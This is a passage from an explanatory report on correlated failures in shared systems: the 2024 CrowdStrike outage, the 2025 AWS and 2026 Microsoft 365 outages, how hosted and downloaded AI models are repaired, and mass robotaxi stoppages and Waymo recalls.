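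The validator failed for a different reason. The definition included the 21st field, so the engineer who wrote the July rule was entitled to use it. The validator checked the rule against the same definition, so it could not detect that the definition was wrong. Running the rule in a real sensor would have revealed the error, because the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The Stack, a technology news site, similarly criticized CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how an update behaved on real computers.

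In its preliminary review on 24 July, CrowdStrike blamed "problematic content data" and a bug in the validator. Its full analysis on 6 August showed that the sensor had carried the defect since February and that the new rule had only triggered it.

### From release to withdrawal

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Only Windows computers that were running version 7.11 or later of its Falcon sensor and were online during those 78 minutes were at risk. Apple and Linux computers did not use the file.

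CrowdStrike released the update just after midnight in New York and just after 2 p.m. in Sydney. Australian offices were open, while many American office computers were unaffected because they were switched off. Servers, hospital equipment and airport systems that run all night were still exposed. The same mistake on an American weekday morning would probably have hit more computers.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 for each minute that the faulty file was available. CrowdStrike withdrew the file faster than Cloudflare withdrew its own in November 2025, but the file reached computers so quickly that even a withdrawal after ten minutes could have left hundreds of thousands of them to repair. Releasing the file to a few computers first would have limited the damage far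 more than withdrawing it sooner.

### Repair by hand

The sensor kept its channel files on the computer's disk. When a crashed computer restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the same bad file and crashed the computer again, often before it could connect to the internet and fetch the corrected version. Some computers won this race. Microsoft passed on reports that virtual machines had recovered after as many as 15 restarts. The others needed someone to do the following:

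1. Start the computer in safe mode or in Windows' recovery system, so that the sensor did not load.
2. If the disk was encrypted, enter its recovery key.
3. Find CrowdStrike's folder among the system files and delete the file whose name began with `C-00000291-`.
4. Restart the computer normally.

Step 2 caused much of the delay. Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that keeps a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop. It normally unlocks the disk automatically, but it may require a 48-digit key when someone starts the computer in an unusual way. Each computer has its own key, which a technician had to look up and type in, or read over the telephone to an employee at home. A company that kept its keys on a server with the same sensor had to repair the server first.

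Cloud virtual machines posed a different difficulty because they have no physical keyboard for a technician to use. Administrators could disconnect a virtual machine's disk, attach it to a working machine, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Microsoft said that CrowdStrike had helped it develop a faster method for its cloud, and that Microsoft was working with Amazon and Google on theirs.

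CrowdStrike measured the recovery by counting how many Windows sensors were in contact with its servers:

| Time since release | Windows sensors online, compared with before the outage |
|---|---|
| 6 days (25 July) | more than 97% |
| Almost 11 days (29 July, evening in the United States) | about 99% |

These figures overstate the recovery of the damaged computers because they include all the sensors that never failed. If the bad file had hit a third of all sensors, for example, 97% online would mean that 9% of the damaged computers were still down. CrowdStrike noted that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so from 29 July it could no longer tell from its count how many of the last 1% were unrepaired and how many were switched off.

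### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures businesses against downtime. Within a week of the outage, it put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

| Sector | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | $1.15 billion |
| Airlines | $0.86 billion |
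| All others | about $1.45 billion |

Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the large US companies it studied, and it modelled a typical loss for each sector. The average loss per affected company was $44 million, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for an airline. The total is a modelled estimate because companies had not yet published their losses. It leaves out smaller companies, public services and every business outside the United States. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, because large companies have to bear the first part of a loss and their policies have low limits.

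The model was rough, judging by Delta Air Lines' own figure. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting the travel of 1.4 million passengers. The Australian radio station 2LT reports that the airline estimated its lost revenue and extra expenses at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million. The net cost of $500 million is three and a half times the model's average for an airline and more than half its total for all six Fortune 500 airlines.

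### Why Delta took longer

Other airlines received the same file but recovered sooner than Delta. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said his company relied more on Windows than its rivals did. He also complained that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike answered that Kurtz had personally contacted Bastian to offer help and received no reply. It later blamed the slow recovery on Delta's failure to modernise its computers.

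The bad file explains why Delta's computers crashed, but not why the airline took days longer to recover than competitors with the same problem. Heavy use of Windows, old systems and slow decisions could each account for some of the difference. If a court holds CrowdStrike responsible for the crash, it may still have to decide how many of the cancellations in those five days Delta could have avoided.

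The US Department of Transportation classed the disruption as within the airline's control, which affects what an airline owes its passengers. It also opened an inquiry into Delta's slow recovery and treatment of customers, including reports of stranded children travelling alone. The department has since closed the inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

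### The lawsuits

CrowdStrike has defeated most of the suits against it, but the largest, from Delta, was still going on in mid-2026.

| Case | Claim | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Gross negligence, trespass and others | Both sides gathering evidence, June 2026 |
| Air passengers against CrowdStrike | Costs and harm from disrupted flights | Dismissed; appeal lost in May 2026 |
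| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Misleading statements to investors | Dismissed in January 2026 |
| Air passengers against Delta | Refused refunds | Some claims going ahead, January 2026 |
| United Airlines against an insurer | $5 million of outage losses | Contested, July 2026 |

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Stempel's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Reuters, 2025). She cited Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

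Delta can also pursue its claim that CrowdStrike trespassed on the airline's computers by changing them without permission. CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta allowed the updates. The trade site ch-aviation reports that Delta accuses CrowdStrike of secretly changing how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. The court has not yet tested that accusation. Ellerbe threw out part of the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its claims of product liability and unfair business practices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

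Damages may be much lower than $500 million. Gizmodo reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to reject the case or to limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". Proof of gross negligence therefore matters, because courts are often unwilling to enforce a contract's limit on damages when a company has been extremely careless.

A federal judge in Texas dismissed the passengers' case against CrowdStrike before any court had examined how the company tested its software. The judge held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, blocked the claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in a one-word decision on 20 May 2026. Two weeks later, the passengers asked all the court's judges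 to review that decision, according to Chiem's *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (2026).

United Airlines was still in dispute with an insurer over its losses in 2026. The airline says that seven insurers paid their shares of its claim and only Homesite refused, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported Homesite's reply that others had already compensated United in full.

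### What CrowdStrike paid

CrowdStrike's accounts allow a rough test of Schneier and Raghavan's argument that a vendor bears only a fraction of the damage it causes. The *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its annual report lists outage costs, after insurance, of $60.1 million for the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million for the following year. A quarterly report adds $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. The total of $196 million is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of losses to the Fortune 500 alone.

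That total leaves out lost sales and the concessions that CrowdStrike offered customers to keep them, so the true share is higher. A large award to Delta would raise it further. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information. Investors do not seem to expect a disaster. In the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike bought back shares at an average of about $366, compared with a closing price of $343 on the day before the outage.

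### Changes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike first fixed the defect itself. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks that it does not read past the end of the list. The tools that build the sensor now compare the number of values it supplies with the number each template expects, and a search with them found no mismatch in any other template. Automated tests now put a real pattern in every field of every template.

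The company also changed how it releases rules. It tests each new rule before release, gives it to a canary group, and then extends it to larger groups, with a waiting period between groups. Customers can choose when and where they receive new rules, as some of McAfee's customers could in 2010. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike's statement that the failure was "now incapable of recurring" applied only to the missing 21st value. Releasing updates in stages is more valuable than that fix because it can limit the damage from defects that nobody has found yet. Customers can now delay updates, but this protects them less than it may seem to, since a company that waits a day relies on others to discover the fault and goes without the newest protection against attackers in the meantime.

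### Moving security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike's measures make a bad file less likely to reach millions of computers, and Microsoft has tried to reduce the harm such a file can do. If a security program runs outside the kernel, an error like the one in July 2024 should stop only that program. The computer would lose some protection but keep working, and it could download a fix.

Security companies run software in the kernel because a program outside it starts later, can monitor less and is easier for an attacker to switch off. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that "significant work remains" before Windows could support a robust security product without any kernel component.

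Microsoft said it could have prevented the outage if not for a 2009 agreement with European regulators, according to TechNadu's *Test Software Bug and EU Agreements Blamed for Global CrowdStrike Outage*. The agreement entitles other security companies to the same access to Windows as Microsoft's own security products. This only partly excuses Microsoft, because it could also treat everyone equally by moving all security products, including its own, out of the kernel.

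In September 2024 Microsoft met CrowdStrike and other security companies to discuss the change. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would give some of them a test version of Windows the next month, so they could build products that run outside the kernel. It also began requiring its security partners to release updates gradually and watch for problems. A new feature, quick machine recovery, lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to the internet from Windows' recovery system and download a repair. In July 2024 this could have saved many technicians from having to visit each machine.

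Moving antivirus software out of the kernel would not have prevented the McAfee failure of 2010. McAfee's program removed a file that Windows needed, rather than causing a memory error, and an antivirus program must be able to remove files wherever it runs. The only protections against that mistake are testing, gradual release and a list of files that the program may never remove.

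## Central service outages compared with failures in separate installations

CrowdStrike's file crashed its customers' computers, so the customers had to repair them. When a central service fails, meaning a service that one operator runs and many users depend on, the users' own computers still work but have nothing to connect to. Someone who cannot open a patient's record may not be able to tell which kind of failure it is, but the two kinds need very different repairs.

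| | Central service | Separate installations |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | The operator's servers | The users' own machines |
| Who can repair it | Only the operator | Each owner, with the vendor's instructions |
| Repairs needed | One change, which the operator copies to its servers | Up to one for every machine |
| Can the fix reach the broken machines? | Usually | Often not, if they cannot start or connect |
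| Can users carry on alone? | Rarely | Yes, on machines that escaped the fault |

CrowdStrike's failure combined the drawbacks of central outages and failures in separate installations. The bad file spread as fast as a fault in a central service, but it broke separate installations, which then had to be repaired. Google Cloud and Cloudflare had purely central failures in 2025, and most of their customers recovered without repairing anything.

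A single repair can still take many hours. Amazon needed more than 14 hours to restore its cloud services in October 2025, and Microsoft needed almost 24 hours to restore email in November 2026.

### Amazon's missing address, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many AWS services keep their own records in DynamoDB, an AWS database. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, DynamoDB lost its address in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to the software that kept the address up to date.

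Programs look up DynamoDB's numerical addresses in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. The right addresses change constantly as AWS adds equipment or removes faulty equipment. A program called the Planner therefore writes one plan after another, each listing the addresses to use, and a program called the Enactor copies the latest plan into the DNS. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that the others could carry on if one stopped. Two of them conflicted:

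1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor quickly applied one of them and began deleting plans that were far out of date.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
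4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every numerical address from the record. With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The Enactors could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours 37 minutes after the failure began. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty record.

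The rest of AWS took another 12 hours to recover. Each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines needs a "lease" from a management program, which must renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage, and a server without a lease could not start new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management computers, which cleared the queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m.

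New virtual machines could then start, but many had no network connection because a second program had its own backlog of settings to send out. Automatic health checks failed on machines whose settings had not arrived, and the system that spreads traffic between servers began taking healthy equipment out of use. Engineers turned off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., though it did not restore its last data-analysis clusters until early the next morning.

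Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, although the copies fell behind. But some services in other regions had hidden dependencies on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one kind of login could not query Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, then blocked legitimate customers because it received invalid account data.

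Afterwards AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them, so other regions presumably had the same latent defect. The unlucky timing occurred only in Virginia. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, about a failure the following week, put the losses from Amazon's outage at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, pass through a group of servers called a gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. The update went out in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) in Information Age, which obtained Microsoft's preliminary report.

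The fix contained a defect that caused "lock contention". A software lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks waited for the same lock that the server ran out of processor time and memory. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can end up waiting. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was less likely to appear.

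Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version dated 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that carried Exchange Online, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft said the gateway could normally have handled all three together. The preliminary report had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue the day before. An even earlier statement, reproduced in Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026), blamed a network capacity upgrade.

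When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent that server's work to healthy ones. These had the same defect and now had a heavier load, so they stopped responding too, much as AT&T's switches had in 1990. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides its equipment into units to keep a failure in one region from spreading to the next, but according to the preliminary report, "a separate issue" had stopped this protection from working.

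Microsoft had two gateway systems of different design, the kind of variety that critics of monoculture recommend. Teams could switch between them. Exchange Online could not leave its gateway "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reprints the preliminary report. A second system is little use as a backup if it is too small for the main service. Here the second system made the outage worse, because Teams moved from it to the defective gateway and added load there.

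The main events, from Information Age, Office Watch and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), were:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves; a few gateway servers later fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive an urgent alert about email |
| 19:20 | They establish that total traffic has not risen and that missing servers are the problem |
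| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass the faulty parts have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | A correction starts to go out, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The outage ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft closes the incident after clearing delayed email |

The isolated failures after Teams moved were a warning, and they began up to 15 hours before the collapse. But a few failed servers are routine in a large fleet, and nobody yet knew that these shared a defect with the rest.

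The staged rollout in July could not have caught the defect, because no stage combined these servers with this much load. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said that rollback and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change several months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour, and 15 hours passed before they could begin to install it.

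The outage disrupted hospitals, police departments, schools and the Japanese government's computer systems. Some doctors could not send patients updates about medication changes. Microsoft's tools for managing office computers also failed, so some customers' technicians lost access to the systems they would normally use in an emergency. Recovery times varied. Redmond lost email for nearly 18 hours, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026), while the official duration was 23 hours 50 minutes.

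### Why restarted servers failed again

Restarting a server cleared the waiting tasks but did not fix the defect. Lamanna wrote that returning servers "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to recover from this. Suppose 1,000 servers share 700,000 requests a second, and the defect makes any server lock up when it receives more than 800 a second. With all the servers working, each receives 700. If 140 are out of service, the other 860 receive about 814 each and begin to fail. Once only 200 are left, engineers restart 100 more. These 300 servers would each receive about 2,330 requests a second, almost three times the limit, so the restarted ones fail within moments.

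The group needs at least 875 servers working at once to carry its normal load (700,000 ÷ 800 = 875). Engineers can try to start that many together, or hold back most of the traffic and admit it gradually. They can also correct the defect so that each server can handle more. If the correction raises the limit to 1,200 requests, 584 servers are enough, but the engineers still cannot safely open the service to everyone after restarting the first hundred. Microsoft installed its correction on groups of servers and restored service region by region.

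The waiting traffic can also exceed the normal load. In Fortune's *Microsoft's Outlook outage didn't end when it was fixed* (2026), Doug Jacobson explains that this is a particular problem with email. People locked out of an ordinary web service mostly stop sending it requests. But people who used other email providers could still write to Microsoft's customers, and their providers kept the messages and repeatedly tried to deliver them. This prevents mail from being lost, but the queue grows for as long as the outage lasts.

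Neither company had prepared for a restart on this scale. Microsoft said that its automated recovery was "not designed to restore service from this broad unresponsive state", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Most recovery tools are built for cases where a few machines have failed and the rest can carry their load. AWS is now building tests of how its server-management program recovers, and will limit incoming work based on queue length.

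### The labour of separate repairs

CrowdStrike's customers did not have to restart one enormous service, but they had far more work to do. If each of the 8.5 million computers took a technician 15 minutes, the total was

8,500,000 × 0.25 hours = 2,125,000 hours,

or more than 1,000 years of full-time work. The true figure could be lower, because some computers recovered after repeated restarts, or higher, since 15 minutes leaves little time for travelling to a machine. At the 30 minutes per machine estimated after McAfee's failure in 2010, the total would double.

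By comparison, 500 Microsoft engineers working without a break throughout the November outage would have spent about 12,000 hours on it, less than 1% as much.

The difference in waiting time is much smaller, because technicians can repair separate machines at the same time. If N machines each need r hours of work and w technicians share the work evenly, the job takes at least N × r ÷ w hours. At 15 minutes per computer, about 89,000 technicians working continuously could have repaired all 8.5 million computers in the 23 hours 50 minutes that Microsoft needed to restore email. In practice, technicians need rest and are not spread evenly. A company with one technician for every 50 damaged computers could finish in 12.5 hours, while one with a technician for every 1,000 would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

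More people would have done little to speed up the central repairs, because Microsoft's engineers had to find the defect, write a correction and restart the servers in that order, and only people who knew the system could help. Customers could only wait, whatever their resources. A hospital hit by CrowdStrike's file could send its technicians to the emergency department first. In a central outage, the operator decides who gets service back first, and Microsoft restored it by region.

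Most of the cost of separate failures also comes from waiting for repairs. At an assumed $50 an hour, 2.1 million hours of repairs would cost about $106 million. Parametrix estimated that large American companies alone lost about 50 times that much.

### Independence and its price

Central repair is easy because the operator can change everyone's service at once, but this also means that one mistake can put everyone out of service. An organisation that runs email on its own server does not depend on Microsoft's gateway. It can postpone an update until others have tried it, or refuse it altogether. Even if its server is no more reliable than Microsoft's, it will probably fail at a different time from other organisations' servers.

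Figures for average reliability can obscure that last advantage. A service with a single outage of 23 hours 50 minutes in a year works for 99.73% of that year. A town's hospital, police force and pharmacy might have about the same reliability if each ran a separate email server that failed for six hours four times a year. If all three depend on one operator, they lose email at the same time, whereas with separate servers the hospital could usually still reach the pharmacy's customers by telephone or the police by email, and technicians from one organisation could help another.

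The drawback of this independence is that owners have to maintain their own machines. The Slammer worm's victims had neglected a patch for six months, and a central operator could have installed it without asking them. Many small organisations would also struggle to match a large cloud company's reliability, so running separate servers could easily give them more total downtime.

Owning a machine does not guarantee control over it. Before the outage, CrowdStrike's customers could not delay its detection rules, although they owned the computers. Some users of a central service can still prepare a fallback. AWS customers with copies of their data in another region could still reach that data.

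Customers can do little to punish a central operator that fails. Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, observed that Microsoft's share price had barely moved and that the company was unlikely to lose many customers. Moving an organisation's email is expensive, and another large operator could fail in the same way.

### Hosted models, downloaded models and robots

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. How easily a defect can be repaired depends largely on who holds the copies.

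| | Hosted model | Vehicle or robot | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The developer | Usually the manufacturer or fleet operator | Each holder of a copy |
| Can a fix reach every copy? | Yes | Only those that are connected and still working | Only if each holder installs it |
| Can users carry on without the developer? | No | For a time, depending on the design | Yes |
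| Can users refuse a change? | Rarely for long | Sometimes | Yes |

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can repair it in one place. The developer can restore earlier weights, change the model's standing instructions or block a harmful kind of request, and users don't have to do anything. Some developers also serve their models through other companies' clouds, so they have to make the repair in a few more places.

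Such a model also has the weaknesses of any central service. The November 2026 outage disrupted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, among other services, although the defect was in the gateway servers. Restarting a hosted model could be as difficult as restarting email was, because programs that call a model often retry automatically after an error. A developer that replaces a hosted model can also give all its users a worse one on the same day.

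A developer that releases a model's weights for download can later publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one and may not know who has a copy. Installing the corrected version is easier than repairing a computer that crashes whenever it starts, because the computer running the model still works and can download a file. But the owner of a crashed computer knows it needs fixing, whereas a model that sometimes gives bad advice may seem to work well, so its owner has less reason to look for a correction. An owner who has trained the old version further would have to repeat that work on the new one, and someone who downloaded the old version because it lacked a safeguard has good reason to keep it.

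The developer's lack of control over downloaded weights also protects their users from a bad update, because nobody can push one to all the copies at once. The copies can still fail together for other reasons, such as an input that many of them receive on the same day. Many people use downloaded weights through a hosting company rather than on their own machines. That company can repair the model for all its customers in one step, but not for other users.

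Vehicles and robots can run their software on board while taking updates and instructions from a central operator. The operator can send a correction to a whole fleet by radio, but a machine that has lost its connection will not receive it. If a machine has stopped in a doorway or a traffic lane, someone may have to go and move it even after the operator corrects its software.

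## Driverless car fleets that failed together

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are probably the first large fleets of machines that a single AI system operates in public. On two occasions, many of them stopped in traffic at about the same time, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Later in 2026 Waymo, an American operator owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, twice recalled its cars because they could drive into closed freeway lanes. Thousands of cars shared that flaw, but Waymo listed only 13 cases of cars entering closed lanes in its first recall and 11 in its second.

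### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go in several cities. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

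*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. A journey that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as under way, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some stopped cars.

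The police suspected a "system failure" and were still investigating on 1 April. Apollo Go's customer service said the cars were running again but gave no details, and Baidu did not immediately comment. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers and that their driving software had not failed. That would fit the voice message and the simultaneous stops, but Zhu was judging from outside the company.

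These early accounts do not explain what failed, why the cars stopped in their lanes instead of pulling over, or why some cars stopped and others apparently did not. According to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's report, Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan as of late 2024. If that is right, and the police figure of 100 is close to the true total, about nine in ten cars were unaffected.

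A few weeks later the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Robotaxi companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. Baidu's failure therefore held back its competitors too, although their cars had kept running.

### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

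The trigger in San Francisco is much clearer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Gioino puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000 cars.

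Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it is making the safest choice. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

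Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 900 cars, each car normally requests help once every three hours, and each request takes an employee one minute. The fleet sends five requests a minute, so ten employees can easily cope. If a power cut makes each moving car request help every 20 minutes, the fleet at first sends 45 requests a minute, but the employees can answer only ten. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 200 cars are moving. The other 700 are stopped, and each waits about 70 minutes for help. Doubling the staff would still leave 500 cars waiting, for 25 minutes each.

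Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that police and rescue workers were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" because they were having to move the robotaxis themselves.

Waymo updated its software to alert the cars to regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions. If the software misjudges some kind of dark junction, more cars will make that mistake before anyone can stop them.

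### Why a safe stop can fail at fleet scale

When an automated car cannot continue, it needs to reach a safe state, which the industry's standard for describing automated driving calls a "minimal risk condition". In practice, the car usually stops. This is often sensible for a single car on an ordinary day, because other drivers can steer around it and a remote employee or a repair crew soon gets it moving.

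A robotaxi can stop safely when other lanes are free and staff are available to help, but hundreds of cars stopping at once use up both. Suppose an ambulance has to pass 20 junctions, each with two lanes in its direction, and each lane has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped robotaxi. The chance that both lanes are blocked at one or more junctions is about 0.2%. If ten times as many cars stop, the chance for each lane rises to 10%, and the ambulance's chance of meeting a complete blockage rises to about 18%. The real risk could be higher, because stopped cars tend to collect at the same junctions.

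Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that some companies sort and assign requests for help badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would.

Stopping is even riskier if the cars do it because they have lost their connection, since remote staff then cannot help them. Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Smith similarly wants the standard to set a minimum, and doubts that a car that stops in a lane of moving traffic to wait for help should be classed as fully able to operate without it. But a car has to drive a little further to reach the roadside, possibly with the fault that triggered the stop. Operators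 therefore have to weigh a small extra risk for each car against the danger of many cars blocking the road together.

### What "recall" means for software

In the United States, a manufacturer recalls vehicles by formally reporting a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and offering a free remedy. Owners of ordinary cars often have to take them to a garage for the repair. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and fixes this kind of defect by changing their software, so it does not have to notify any owners, and the cars stay in the fleet.

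A software recall may come after the repair. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving on past school buses whose red lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated all of its more than 3,000 cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is dated 10 December.

A recall can also begin before a full repair exists. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another Waymo recall while the company was still developing a remedy. In the meantime, Waymo had tightened the weather-related limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps.

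### Two recalls for closed freeway lanes

The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks on 11 April, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

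As with the 737 MAX, every copy had the flaw but needed a trigger, in this case a closed lane. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, probably because several cars came to the same roadworks. Unlike a badly calibrated sensor, which affects one aircraft, a confusing row of cones can mislead every robotaxi that passes until someone moves the cones or redirects the cars.

Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The fix improved recognition, changed those priorities and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo installed it in all the affected cars between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

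Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones.

California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a second recall on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

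| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Generations of driving system | Fifth | Fifth and sixth |
| Recorded entries | 13 in 38 days | 11 in 40 days |
| Immediate measure | Restricted freeway driving | Stopped freeway driving |
| Software remedy | In all cars by 29 June | Still in development in late November |

The problem most likely returned because there was no single mistake to correct, unlike at AT&T, where engineers had one piece of faulty code to repair. Waymo's engineers can replay the 13 recorded entries, but the next road crew will arrange its signs and cones differently. Even within the first recall, the cars in Phoenix had missed ramp signs, while those near San Francisco had driven between cones. A repair can therefore work on every known example and still leave the cars unable to recognise closed lanes reliably.

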